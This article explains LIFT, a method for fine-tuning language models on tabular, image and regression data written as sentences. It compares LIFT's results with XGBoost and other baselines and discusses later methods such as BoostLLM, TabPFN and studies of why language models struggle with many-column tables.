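# Dimitris Papailiopoulos and LIFT: fine-tuning language models on data written as sentences

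## What did LIFT set out to test, and how does it work?

Language-Interfaced Fine-Tuning (LIFT) is a way of training a language model to make predictions from non-language data, such as flower measurements or image pixels, by first writing the data as sentences. Dinh, Zeng and seven colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison presented it in their paper *LIFT* at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2022. They wanted to know whether a language model can learn a task that has nothing to do with language if only the form of the data changes and the model and its training procedure stay the same as for ordinary text.

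A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text. A token is a word, part of a word or a few digits that the model handles as one unit. The model is first trained to do this on a very large body of text, in a general stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on examples of one task. For a language task, such as answering questions, the model doesn't need to be rebuilt, because the questions and answers are already text. The tasks in the LIFT paper come from an older part of machine learning, in which a sample is usually a row in a table and each column holds one input value, or feature. The task is either classification, which means predicting which of several classes the sample belongs to, or regression, which means predicting a number.

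Engineers who wanted to use a language model for such a task usually replaced its input and output layers. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they would replace the layer that turns words into vectors with one that turns image patches into vectors. They would also replace the output layer, which normally scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that has ten outputs, and change the loss function (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) to match.

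Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) had used this approach in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. Their Frozen Pretrained Transformer (FPT) started from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and froze its self-attention and feedforward layers. Those layers hold nearly all of the weights, and only the attention layers let one position in the sequence affect another. They trained new linear input and output layers, along with GPT-2's existing positional embeddings, which mark each token's position, and layer-norm parameters, which rescale signals inside the network. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained about 107,000 of the network's 124 million parameters, or 0.086%. Across seven tasks, from bitwise arithmetic to classifying protein folds, FPT did about as well as transformers trained in full on the task.

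There was already evidence, then, that the inner layers of a language model are useful for more than language. But FPT needs new input and output layers for every task. For the photographs, the input layer takes 16 numbers per patch and the output layer returns ten scores; for the proteins, the input is one of 25 amino-acid types and the output is one of 1,195 folds. No text is involved, since the new input layer learns to feed vectors straight into the frozen network. Dinh and colleagues took FPT as their main inspiration and asked whether they could do without the new layers. In their own comparison, FPT was slightly more accurate than LIFT.

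Tuan Dinh and Yuchen Zeng share first authorship of the LIFT paper. Dimitris Papailiopoulos is eighth of the nine authors, and Kangwook Lee is last. Papailiopoulos works on machine learning, coding theory and optimization, and in recent years particularly on large language models. Microsoft's page *Dimitris Papailiopoulos* lists him as a principal researcher in the AI Frontiers lab of Microsoft Research and an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The university's page *Dimitris Papailiopoulos* lists him in electrical and computer engineering, on leave from fall 2025 to spring 2026.

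Papailiopoulos and his colleagues wanted to find out what LIFT can and cannot do, what properties the resulting models have, and whether known techniques, such as warming the model up on synthetic data, improve it. By their own account, they were not trying to set records. The paper reports a fair number of cases where LIFT loses to a specialised method, and these help show where LIFT stops working.

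### One flower, from table to sentence and back

The Iris dataset, a classic teaching example, gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Suppose one flower has a sepal length of 5.1 centimetres, a sepal width of 3.5, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.2, and is a setosa.

LIFT begins with serialization, which means writing the row as a string of text by a fixed template. If the columns have meaningful names, the template can use them:

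`An Iris plant with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4, and petal width 0.2 is setosa.`

The generic template drops the names and numbers the features instead, so that it fits any table:

`When we have x1=5.1, x2=3.5, x3=1.4, x4=0.2, what should be y?###y=setosa@@@`

The `###` separates the question from the answer, and the `@@@` marks the end of the answer. Both follow a convention that OpenAI recommended to users of its fine-tuning service. The markers have no built-in meaning, so the model learns their function from the examples. Without a learned stopping point, it would keep generating tokens past the answer. Of the two templates, the one with feature names lets the model use whatever it learned about petals and sepals in pretraining, and on some datasets the names raised accuracy.

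Every row of the training set goes through the same template. The result is a file of sentences, and the second step is to fine-tune the model on that file as if it were any other text. The loss is the usual one for language models, the cross-entropy loss. For a string of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given all the tokens before it. Treat "setosa" as a single token for simplicity. If the model has reached `y=` and gives "setosa" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.99 it adds 0.01. Training adjusts the weights so that the sum falls.

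A classifier estimates the probability of a label given the features, and a language model estimates the probability of a continuation given the beginning of a text. The template puts the features in the beginning and the label in the continuation, so a language model can act as a classifier without any change to its code. Only experiments could show whether layers trained on prose would learn from strings of digits how petal length relates to species.

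To classify a new flower, the user fills in the same template up to the `###` and lets the model continue. A few lines of ordinary code then parse the output. For classification, the code compares the generated text with the class names. For regression, it converts the text into a number. If the model produces `y=10.35@@@extratokens`, for example, the code keeps the part before the `@@@` and extracts 10.35.

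Because the output layer still covers the whole vocabulary, the model can generate text that is not a valid answer. An FPT classifier with ten outputs cannot do this, since it always picks the highest-scoring of the ten. In classification, Dinh and colleagues counted an output that matched no class as a misclassification, though they note that choosing the class with the most similar spelling might improve accuracy. In regression, when an output did not parse as a number, they raised the temperature, which controls randomness in generation, from 0 to 0.75 and repeated the inference up to five times. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so a second attempt would repeat the first. If every attempt failed, they used the average of the target values in the training set. Invalid outputs made up about 1% or less in most of the cases they tested.

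The authors describe this approach as almost "no-code machine learning", meaning that a user who can write a sentence template needs neither programming skill nor a background in the field. The description is partly justified, since LIFT takes raw values, while most of the standard methods need features on a common scale to perform well. But it fits a commercial fine-tuning service, where the user uploads a file of sentences, better than it fits the open model in the same paper, for which the authors still had to choose learning rates and batch sizes and find graphics cards with enough memory. They hoped that the simplicity would open machine learning to the general public, even in sensitive areas such as lending and medical diagnosis, but they also warned that a pretrained model may bring social biases into such decisions, especially when the prompt includes feature names.

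### Models, data and measures

Dinh and colleagues used two pretrained models, both small and old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they ran in a compressed version with 8-bit weights. They tuned it with LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with

$$W + BA,$$

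where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. The saving is large. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries, whereas an addition of rank 8 (with $B$ eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high) has about 65,000. LoRA does add trainable parts during fine-tuning, but the input and output layers and the loss remain those of the language model, and that is the sense in which LIFT leaves the architecture alone.

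The paper calls the other model "GPT-3", but in the main tables this means Ada, the smallest version OpenAI offered, not the better-known version with about 175 billion parameters. The larger versions appear only in supplementary comparisons. OpenAI did not release the weights, so the researchers tuned Ada through the company's interface, using the default settings except for a multiplier on the learning rate. GPT-J matters more for reproducibility because other researchers can obtain the same model and repeat the runs.

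The researchers also tried in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They put labelled examples, written as sentences, in the prompt and asked for a prediction. This method can use only as many examples as fit in the prompt, which was between 14 and 50 for the tables they tested.

Their classification data came from three places. Five synthetic sets scatter 2,000 points over a plane in patterns such as concentric circles or interlocking half-moons, some of which no straight line can separate. The real tables come from OpenML, a public repository, and those in the main comparison range from 60 to 5,620 rows, 4 to 216 features, and 2 to 100 classes. The images are MNIST digits and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, plus a version of each with the pixels in scrambled order. Because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, the researchers cropped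 each MNIST image from 28 by 28 pixels to 18 by 18. The model then received 324 whole numbers between 0 and 255, row by row from the top left, with no indication that they formed a picture.

For regression, the researchers wrote six functions: linear, quadratic, exponential, cosine, absolute value (the ℓ1-norm) and piecewise linear with jumps. They drew each feature at random between −10 and 10 and added a little noise to the result. The linear function is the average of the features, which makes it a very easy target. They used 1, 2, 50 or 100 features, so that the same function could be an easy test or a very hard one. They also used four real datasets: medical insurance charges, the output of a power plant, the response of a servo mechanism, and students' grades.

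The authors compared LIFT with standard machine-learning methods, including logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, Gaussian processes and gradient-boosted trees. Gradient-boosted trees, of which XGBoost is a common version, add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The authors tuned some settings of most methods, including LIFT, on held-out data. For GPT-J, the main setting was the number of passes over the training set. They did not tune polynomial regression but fixed it at degree 3, because higher degrees ran out of memory.

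The measure for classification is accuracy, the share of test samples with the right label. A useful floor is the majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common class. On balanced data with two classes it scores 50%, but on the table of wholesale customers it already reaches 68%, and an accuracy of 70% there would mean very little. For regression the authors mostly report the relative absolute error,

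$$\mathrm{RAE} = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{\sum_i |\bar{y} - y_i|},$$

with $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction, $y_i$ the true value and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the true values. A score of 0 is perfect and a score of 1 is no better than predicting the mean every time. The rule for invalid outputs fits this scale neatly: a model that never managed to produce a number would fall back on the training mean for every sample, and would score about 1.

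## How well does it classify, compared with methods built for tables?

On tables with only a few classes, LIFT's accuracy was usually within a few points of the standard methods, though it seldom beat the best of them. Dinh and colleagues compared it with seven baselines on 14 tables from OpenML. The accuracies below, in percent, are for LIFT with GPT-3 (the small Ada version), XGBoost, and whichever baseline did best on each table.

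| Table | Rows | Features | Classes | LIFT | XGBoost | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 440 | 8 | 2 | 84.85 | 85.23 | 88.64 |
| Pollution | 60 | 15 | 2 | 63.89 | 63.89 | 77.78 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | 2 | 94.90 | 95.87 | 95.87 |
| Hill-Valley | 1,212 | 100 | 2 | 99.73 | 59.26 | 77.78 |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 3 | 97.0 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| TAE | 151 | 5 | 3 | 65.59 | 66.67 | 67.74 |
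| CMC | 1,473 | 9 | 3 | 57.74 | 52.43 | 57.29 |
| Wine | 178 | 13 | 3 | 92.59 | 97.22 | 100.00 |
| Vehicle | 846 | 18 | 4 | 70.20 | 73.14 | 81.18 |
| LED | 500 | 7 | 10 | 69.33 | 66.00 | 72.00 |
| Optdigits | 5,620 | 64 | 10 | 98.99 | 97.48 | 97.95 |
| Mfeat | 2,000 | 216 | 10 | 93.08 | 96.75 | 98.83 |
| Margin | 1,600 | 64 | 100 | 59.37 | 70.21 | 81.98 |
| Texture | 1,599 | 64 | 100 | 67.50 | 70.73 | 83.44 |

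Against XGBoost alone, LIFT with GPT-3 won on four tables (Hill-Valley, CMC, LED and Optdigits), tied on Pollution and lost on nine, eight of them by less than five points. With GPT-J, it won on two, tied on two and lost on ten. LIFT with GPT-3 ranked among the top three methods on only six of these 14 tables, although Dinh and colleagues write that LIFT does so in most cases. XGBoost might also have done better with more tuning, since they tuned only the depth of its trees, choosing from three values.

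Several of the tables are too small for such differences to be strong evidence. Pollution has 60 rows. If the test set was a fifth of them, as the reported accuracies suggest, it had 12 rows, and each row was worth more than eight points. On Iris, the gap between LIFT and XGBoost is about one flower. Spambase and Optdigits are better evidence because they have thousands of rows. LIFT scored one point below XGBoost on Spambase and one and a half points above it on Optdigits.

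Accuracy also doesn't show how well a method finds a rare class. On a table called PizzaCutter3, always predicting the majority class gives 88.04% accuracy, and LIFT with GPT-J scored only 83.89%. Yet LIFT found a third of the rare cases, while XGBoost found 28% and the support vector machine found none.

Tests on synthetic data confirm that LIFT can learn curved boundaries. On points arranged in concentric circles, logistic regression did no better than chance, while LIFT with GPT-3 reached 81.17% accuracy, close to the support vector machine's 83.08%. LIFT was less reliable when the training labels contained errors, at least with GPT-J, the open model. When the researchers corrupted a fifth of the labels in the half-moon data, LIFT's accuracy with GPT-J fell from 99.58% to 79.88%. With GPT-3 it fell only to 94.25%, and the support vector machine stayed at 100%.

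On MNIST, LIFT with GPT-3 reached 98.15% accuracy, ahead of all seven baselines, none of which was designed for images. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained for another experiment in the same paper, reached 99.22%. On the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, LIFT and the support vector machine were less than half a percentage point apart.

LIFT did worst when there were many classes. In the Margin and Texture tables, the task is to identify which of 100 plants a sample comes from, with about 16 rows per plant. On Margin, LIFT got 59.37% with GPT-3 and barely 50% with GPT-J, while the support vector machine got 81.98%. Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, scored below the smaller Ada on both tables. A shortage of examples is probably only part of the reason. Dinh and colleagues found that LIFT needs more training samples as the number of classes grows, but logistic regression passed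 81% on both tables with the same number of rows per plant.

### The Hill-Valley table

Hill-Valley is an outlier. LIFT scored close to 100% on it with either model, while the best baseline, logistic regression, scored 77.78% and the random forest 51.44%. Averaged over all 14 tables, LIFT with GPT-3 is 1.4 points ahead of XGBoost, but without Hill-Valley it is 1.6 points behind. Dinh and colleagues do not explain the Hill-Valley result.

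The kind of data may explain the result. Each row of *Hill-Valley* (Graham and Oppacher, 2008) contains 100 heights which, plotted in order, form either a bump or a dip, and the task is to tell which. The curves are simulated, according to *Evaluation of a Tree-based Pipeline Optimization Tool for Automating Data Science* (2016). Some versions have uneven terrain that hides the shape, but Graham and Oppacher note in the OpenML copy's description that it is the smooth version, with the original training and test files merged.

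A person who saw the curve would classify it at a glance, but most of the baselines don't use the order of the columns. Shuffling the 100 columns the same way in every row would leave logistic regression or a random forest with essentially the same problem. A language model processes the heights in sequence, so it could learn whether they rise and then fall. Results on MNIST provide some evidence that LIFT does use order. When Dinh and colleagues scrambled the pixels, the accuracy of LIFT with GPT-3 dropped from 98.15% to 96.25%, while XGBoost's hardly changed. They did not scramble the columns of Hill-Valley, which would have tested this directly.

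GPT-J and GPT-3 may also have memorised the data. The files have been public since 2008, so the models' pretraining text may have included them with their labels. Testing on newly simulated curves, which no model could have seen, would show whether this matters. Until someone runs these two tests, Hill-Valley is weak evidence that LIFT is better than methods built for tables.

### What does leaving the architecture alone cost?

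LIFT keeps the language model's own input and output layers. To see whether this hurts performance, Dinh and colleagues also trained GPT-J as FPT does, replacing the input layer, the output layer or both. They tested all the versions on six datasets.

| Dataset | LIFT | New output layer only | New input layer only | Both new (FPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 96.17 | 96.67 | 96.75 | 96.75 |
| Two circles | 75.92 | 76.33 | 69.83 | 74.33 |
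| Iris | 96.67 | 97.78 | 81.11 | 96.67 |
| Customers | 85.23 | 88.26 | 86.74 | 87.88 |
| Wine | 93.52 | 99.07 | 92.59 | 100.00 |
| LED | 65.33 | 71.67 | 68.67 | 73.00 |

Replacing only the output layer did better than LIFT on all six datasets. The gain was about half a point on the two synthetic sets, but 5.6 points on Wine and 6.3 on LED. Replacing only the input layer gave mixed results, with a loss of more than 15 points on Iris. On this evidence, reading the features as text lowers accuracy only slightly, and most of the loss comes from giving the answer in words. The authors suggest that training a new output layer is much like fitting a linear classifier, which is easier than learning a new encoding of the input. Invalid answers were too rare to explain a six-point gap.

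The datasets are small, and two more correct predictions would close most of the gap on Wine. Still, replacing the output layer gives higher accuracy than LIFT in every comparison, so it is the better choice for a user who has the model's weights and cares mainly about accuracy. GPT-3 users did not have that option, which gave LIFT a practical advantage there.

Later methods found another way to prevent invalid answers while keeping the language model's output layer. Instead of letting the model write freely, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BoostLLM*, compute a score for each class name $c$:

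$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\log P(c \mid \text{prompt})}{n_c}.$$

Here $P(c \mid \text{prompt})$ is the probability that the model would continue the prompt with the class name $c$, and $n_c$ is the number of tokens in that name. Dividing by $n_c$ keeps long names from scoring lower just because of their length. The prediction is the class with the highest score, so it is always one of the allowed classes.

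### Later methods that write rows as text

By 2026 LIFT was one of the older baselines in its field. Wang and colleagues report that LIFT, with GPT-3.5 as the language model, averaged 61.5% accuracy with 64 training rows, 61.0% with 256 and 70.3% with all the rows. They took these figures from Ye and colleagues' paper on DeLTa, a rival method that uses GPT-4o without training it, and did not run LIFT themselves. On the same three sizes, DeLTa scored 66.0%, 70.0% and 81.6%, and BoostLLM, with a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 72.1%, 76.6% and 84.6%.

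With 64 rows, LIFT beat TabLLM, a 2023 method from Hegselmann and colleagues that also fine-tunes a language model on rows written as sentences. With all the rows, TabLLM was ahead by nearly eight points. The systems use different language models, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of LIFT's training method. The rise from 61.0% to 70.3% is also hard to interpret because the average for all rows leaves out Jannis, a large dataset that the other two averages include.

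A second experiment by Wang and colleagues is more useful here because it uses the same language model throughout and includes XGBoost. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model, using the TabLLM recipe, and compared the result with XGBoost and their own boosted version. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks the true members of a class above the rest. The scores are averages over nine datasets, or six in the last column.

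| Training rows | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 57.9 | 59.9 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.0 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 71.7 | 75.7 | 77.6 |
| Boosted fine-tuning | 59.9 | 63.0 | 68.2 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 83.0 |

Plain fine-tuning does slightly better than XGBoost with 4 or 8 training rows and worse from 16 onwards. This fits the common expectation that pretraining helps most when there is very little training data.

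BoostLLM closes the gap by borrowing the idea behind XGBoost. It trains a series of small additions to the same language model, each correcting the errors that the earlier ones left. If $F_{r-1}$ is the combined score after $r-1$ rounds, the next round adds a correction $f_r$, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$:

$$F_r(c \mid x) = F_{r-1}(c \mid x) + \eta f_r(c \mid x).$$

The method also trains an XGBoost model first and puts its decision rules into a second version of the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested how much these rules contribute, using 128 training rows. Plain fine-tuning, the approach LIFT uses, scored 74.8, and averaging five separately trained additions raised this only to 76.1. Boosting without any tree rules reached 78.8, about level with XGBoost's 78.5, and the full method reached 79.7. Most of the gain therefore came from boosting. A language model trained on sentences can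 match a good tabular method, though plain fine-tuning did not do so in this test.

### Models pretrained on tables

Tabular foundation models take table rows directly as input, without converting them to sentences. TabPFN, for example, is a transformer pretrained on a large collection of synthetic tables. It takes a new table's labelled rows together with the rows to classify, and predicts the missing labels without further training.

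In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-3 Plus with language models that had no labelled examples, only a description of the task and the column names. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is random guessing. Over 32 real tables, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 or 0.72, and TabPFN-3 Plus, with 16 labelled rows, scored 0.73 or 0.75 (the paper gives two slightly different sets of averages). Sixteen rows is very little data, so the result is narrow, but it does mean that a language model can save someone from labelling the first dozen or so examples.

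The advantage depended on the table. On synthetic data, the language models performed near chance once the intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in, passed about 9. On eight industrial tables with free text in some columns, such as product reviews or clinical notes, the language models did better without examples than TabPFN-3 Plus with 16. A method that writes everything as text suits such tables. For purely numerical tables with plenty of labels, neither this work nor BoostLLM gives a reason to prefer plain fine-tuning to a tabular method.

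### Why more columns defeated Claude Opus 4.6

Language models without fine-tuning often do worse on tables than much older methods. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) investigated why in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the training rows, their labels and the test rows in a single message. The model had no tools and had to return all its predictions in one reply. They started with 19 small datasets and removed four that the model seemed to have memorised and four on which no baseline could learn anything. They then compared the model with eight standard classifiers on the remaining 11 and tested five explanations for its poor results.

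- Overlapping classes. They moved one class away from the other in five steps. Every method improved, but Claude improved least, and even with the classes fully separated it got only about 40% of the way from the majority-class baseline to full accuracy.
- The table format. They put the correct answer in one column, among up to 60 others. Claude found and copied it almost every time, so it had no trouble reading columns.
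- Long decimals. Rounding the numbers to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference. (A rounded number is still text, so this rules out excess digits rather than every effect of writing numbers as tokens.)
- Too many predictions at once. Asking for a half or a quarter of the test rows at a time did not help.
- Too many columns. This was the only explanation that survived.

To vary the number of columns without simply throwing information away, they used random projection. Each new column is a weighted sum of all the original ones, with weights drawn at random:

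$$z = Rx,$$

where $x$ holds the $D$ original features and $R$ is a random matrix with $d$ rows and $D$ columns. With enough new columns, the distances between samples stay roughly as they were. As $d$ increased, the standard classifiers stayed level or improved, because more of the original signal came through. Claude was the only one of the nine methods to get worse, and from about 16 columns it did no better than the majority-class baseline on most datasets.

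They then repeated the test on 20 synthetic datasets, expanding each from two features to as many as 64, and Claude's accuracy still fell quickly. This version is more convincing because the extra features were only new mixtures of the original two, so the task itself never became harder.

With two features, Claude behaved much like a method that classifies each point by the labels of its neighbours. A Gaussian process, which works roughly this way, agreed with it on 91.6% of points. With more features, none of 252 versions of standard methods agreed with it on more than 64.8% of predictions, and adding noise to imitate guessing raised the best agreement only to 65.2%. The researchers don't claim to know what goes wrong inside the model. They recommend models built for tables instead, and cite one of their own, Nexus, but did not test any such model.

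Garnelo and Czarnecki limit their claims to learning from the prompt, while LIFT changes the model's weights, so these results don't refute LIFT. Garnelo and Czarnecki do say that fine-tuned language models of this kind have stayed within a few dozen features, but LIFT's results contradict that. It scored 98.99% on Optdigits with 64 features, 93.08% on Mfeat with 216, and 98.15% on MNIST with 324 pixel values. Fine-tuning also avoids the limit that prompt length puts on the number of rows. By Garnelo and Czarnecki's estimate, a table of 100,000 rows and 20 columns would need a prompt of about 16 million tokens, while LIFT needs room for only one row at a time. The comparison isn't controlled, since the models and most of the datasets differ, and LIFT did badly at regression with 50 or more features. Running the random-projection test on a fine-tuned model would show whether training removes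 the problem.

### Did the models already know the answers?

Garnelo and Czarnecki's check for memorisation bears more directly on LIFT, whose comparison includes two of the same datasets, Iris and Wine. They removed every row of one class from the training data, then asked Claude to predict the labels of those rows. A standard classifier must score zero, since it can't predict a class it has never seen. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and to a large extent on Wine and a set of banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude that it had memorised these datasets in pretraining.

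The check may overstate the problem. In the main experiments, the prompt specified that labels were whole numbers starting from 0. If the prompt for this check did the same, Claude could have inferred that the test rows belonged to the missing class because they looked unlike anything in the training data. This would be easiest where the classes are far apart, as they are in Iris and Wine. Even if GPT-J and GPT-3 had seen both datasets, that didn't help LIFT much, since LIFT trailed the best baseline on each.

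Dinh and colleagues generated the synthetic circles and half-moons for their experiments, so the pretraining text could not have included those points with their labels. LIFT must have learned to classify them from the training examples, although these sets have only two features. For data with hundreds of features, the best evidence is the scrambled version of MNIST. MNIST is well known, but its scrambled images, written as strings of numbers, are very unlikely to appear anywhere in the pretraining text. LIFT with GPT-3 still classified 96.25% of them correctly.

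## How well does it predict numbers, and what does writing them as text cost?

LIFT predicts numbers fairly well from one or two features and badly from 50 or more. The table gives the relative absolute error (RAE) that Dinh and colleagues measured on six synthetic functions for a Gaussian process, gradient-boosted trees and LIFT with GPT-3. An RAE of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean.

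| Function | LIFT, 1 feature | Gaussian process, 1 | Boosted trees, 1 | LIFT, 50 features | Gaussian process, 50 | Boosted trees, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| Quadratic | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Exponential | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Cosine | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Absolute value | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
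| Piecewise linear | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

With one feature, LIFT follows the shape of most of the functions but predicts all six less accurately than both other methods. With 50 features, it does worse than predicting the mean on five of the six. Boosted trees also learn almost nothing there, so most of these tests are weak evidence about LIFT in particular. The linear function, a plain average of the features, is more informative because the Gaussian process still predicts it well. With 100 features, LIFT's error on this function rises to 2.14, against 0.64 for the Gaussian process.

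The RAE exaggerates this decline. The average of many random numbers stays close to zero, so guessing the mean becomes more accurate as features are added. By a rough calculation, the target's typical distance from its mean falls from 5 with one feature to 0.65 with 50 and 0.46 with 100. This implies that LIFT's average error on the original scale roughly tripled, from about 0.3 with one feature to 0.8 with 50 and 1.0 with 100.

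On the four real datasets, LIFT with GPT-3 did much better.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | LIFT, GPT-3 | LIFT, GPT-J | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Servo | 167 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Insurance | 1,338 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Student grades | 649 | 33 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

It had the lowest error on insurance charges and student grades, and came close to boosted trees on the power plant. The paper reports that it ranked in the top two on all four datasets, but it came third on Servo. The insurance result is noisy. With 80% of the training rows, the same template had an error of 0.31, worse than the random forest's 0.27, though four other templates had errors between 0.11 and 0.19. GPT-J was far less reliable, and on Servo it did worse than predicting the mean.

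### Is the loss function to blame?

Dinh and colleagues suggest that LIFT struggles with regression because of the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the true value is 1.00, a prediction of 0.99 is off by only 0.01 but differs in three characters, while 5.00 is off by 4 and differs in one. A real tokenizer may group several digits into one token, which changes the count but not the problem. *RELISH* (2026), a paper on a rival method, also objects that cross-entropy does not favour 0.9 over 0.1 when the target is 1.0, as squared error does. Dinh and colleagues chose the final model by its RAE because the RAE sometimes improved during training when the loss did not.

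The objection is correct, but it doesn't follow that a model trained this way must predict badly. Dinh and colleagues do not make the following argument, which comes from the definition of the loss. A language model builds the probability of a number $y$ from the probabilities of its tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

Averaged over the true distribution $p$, the loss is

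$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures the randomness in the data, and training cannot change it. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when the two agree. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every number its correct probability, including the near misses. Squared error barely penalizes an answer of 0.99 when the true value is 1.00, but cross-entropy doesn't account for how close the two numbers are, so the model needs examples to learn that they tend to occur in similar circumstances. Writing numbers as text should therefore increase the amount of data the model needs without changing the best result it can reach.

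Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, worked out how this cost grows with precision. They wrote numbers between 0 and 1 in binary, so that $k$ bits divide the range into $2^k$ bins, each of width $h = 2^{-k}$. If a model estimates a smooth density $f$ from $N$ samples, its expected squared error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Nh} + \frac{h^2}{12}\,S, \qquad \text{where } S = \int_0^1 \left(\frac{df}{du}\right)^2 du.$$

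The first term is the error from having few samples in each bin, and each extra bit doubles it. With 1,024 samples, it is about 0.03 at 5 bits and 1 at 10 bits. The second term is the error from using coarse bins. It grows with $S$, which measures how steeply the density changes, and each extra bit divides it by four.

The formula assumes a model flexible enough to fit any pattern of bins, including pure noise. In Song and Bahri's simulations with 1,024 samples and more than nine bits, a small transformer did better than the formula predicts, while a histogram followed it closely. They attribute the difference to the transformer's tendency to learn smooth distributions. If so, training supplies some of the information about distance that the loss leaves out.

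An experiment in the LIFT paper also suggests that the model learns more than isolated strings. Dinh and colleagues made six datasets of 1,000 samples in which the standard deviation of the noise rose steadily from 0 at $x=-10$ to 2 at $x=10$. They then drew 20 predictions at each of 103 points, with the temperature set to 1 so that the model picked each token at random according to its probabilities. The spread of the predictions nearly matched the noise in the data. The comparison is mainly visual, and a standard deviation estimated from 20 draws is uncertain by about 16%, but a model that treated numbers as unrelated strings would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

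Some of LIFT's error may come from how it picks its answer. In the main tests, it took the most probable token at each step. Song and Bahri note that the best single prediction is the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error and the most probable value for exact matches. Since RAE uses absolute error, the median of many sampled predictions would suit it better. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes a similar way to combine several samples into one prediction. Dinh and colleagues sampled multiple predictions for the noise experiment but did not report the median's error.

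### What later regression models achieved

To test the output side separately, Song and Bahri fed ordinary numerical features into the same kind of network and changed only its final part, the head. One head wrote the answer digit by digit and was trained with cross-entropy. Another returned a single number and was trained with squared error. The digit-writing head did better on most of the real regression tasks from OpenML, with up to 10,000 training rows. On some tasks it also worked with only about ten rows, where the single-number head was numerically unstable.

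They also used synthetic functions with about 100,000 training points and measured Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. Writing the answer as digits made little difference. With 5 features, the digit-writing head scored 89.56 out of 100 and the ordinary head 89.08. With 20 features, the digit-writing head scored 86.11 and the ordinary head 86.78.

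*Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) reports a larger gap in favour of text. The models predicted the performance of neural-network designs after training on several collections whose scores had very different ranges. A model that wrote its answer as text reached a rank correlation of 0.800, while one with an ordinary regression head reached 0.478, or 0.717 after the researchers rescaled each collection's scores. Part of the advantage of text is that it doesn't require this rescaling. Rank correlation measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so it could miss errors in their size.

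Given these results, the loss function is unlikely to be the main reason LIFT fails with 50 features. More likely, LIFT fails because it also has to read all 50 features as text, with too few examples to learn how they combine. Dinh and colleagues could have tested this by giving GPT-J a numerical output layer, as they did for classification, but they report no such test for regression. Song and Bahri's setting was also easier than LIFT's, because their model used one token per digit and could produce only valid numbers.

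With enough data, a model can read and write numbers as text and still predict well. *OmniPred* (2024) describes language models trained on records from Google Vizier, a large database of optimization experiments. After training on many tasks together, these models often beat boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. In LIFT, the model had only one small table to learn from, besides its pretraining.

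Researchers are still looking for alternatives to training on tokens alone. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) still has the model write its answer as text but adds reinforcement learning, which can reward the model for the finished number. *RELISH* leaves the language model frozen and trains a separate head that refines its estimate over several steps and returns a number directly instead of text.

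### Where decimal notation shows

The way LIFT reads numbers also affects its classifications. Dinh and colleagues trained a small neural network on points arranged in spirals, saved it at several stages, and used each version to label 2,000 new points. The boundaries between classes became more intricate at each stage. LIFT learned their rough shapes, but its boundaries ran parallel to the axes and had jagged, fractal-like edges.

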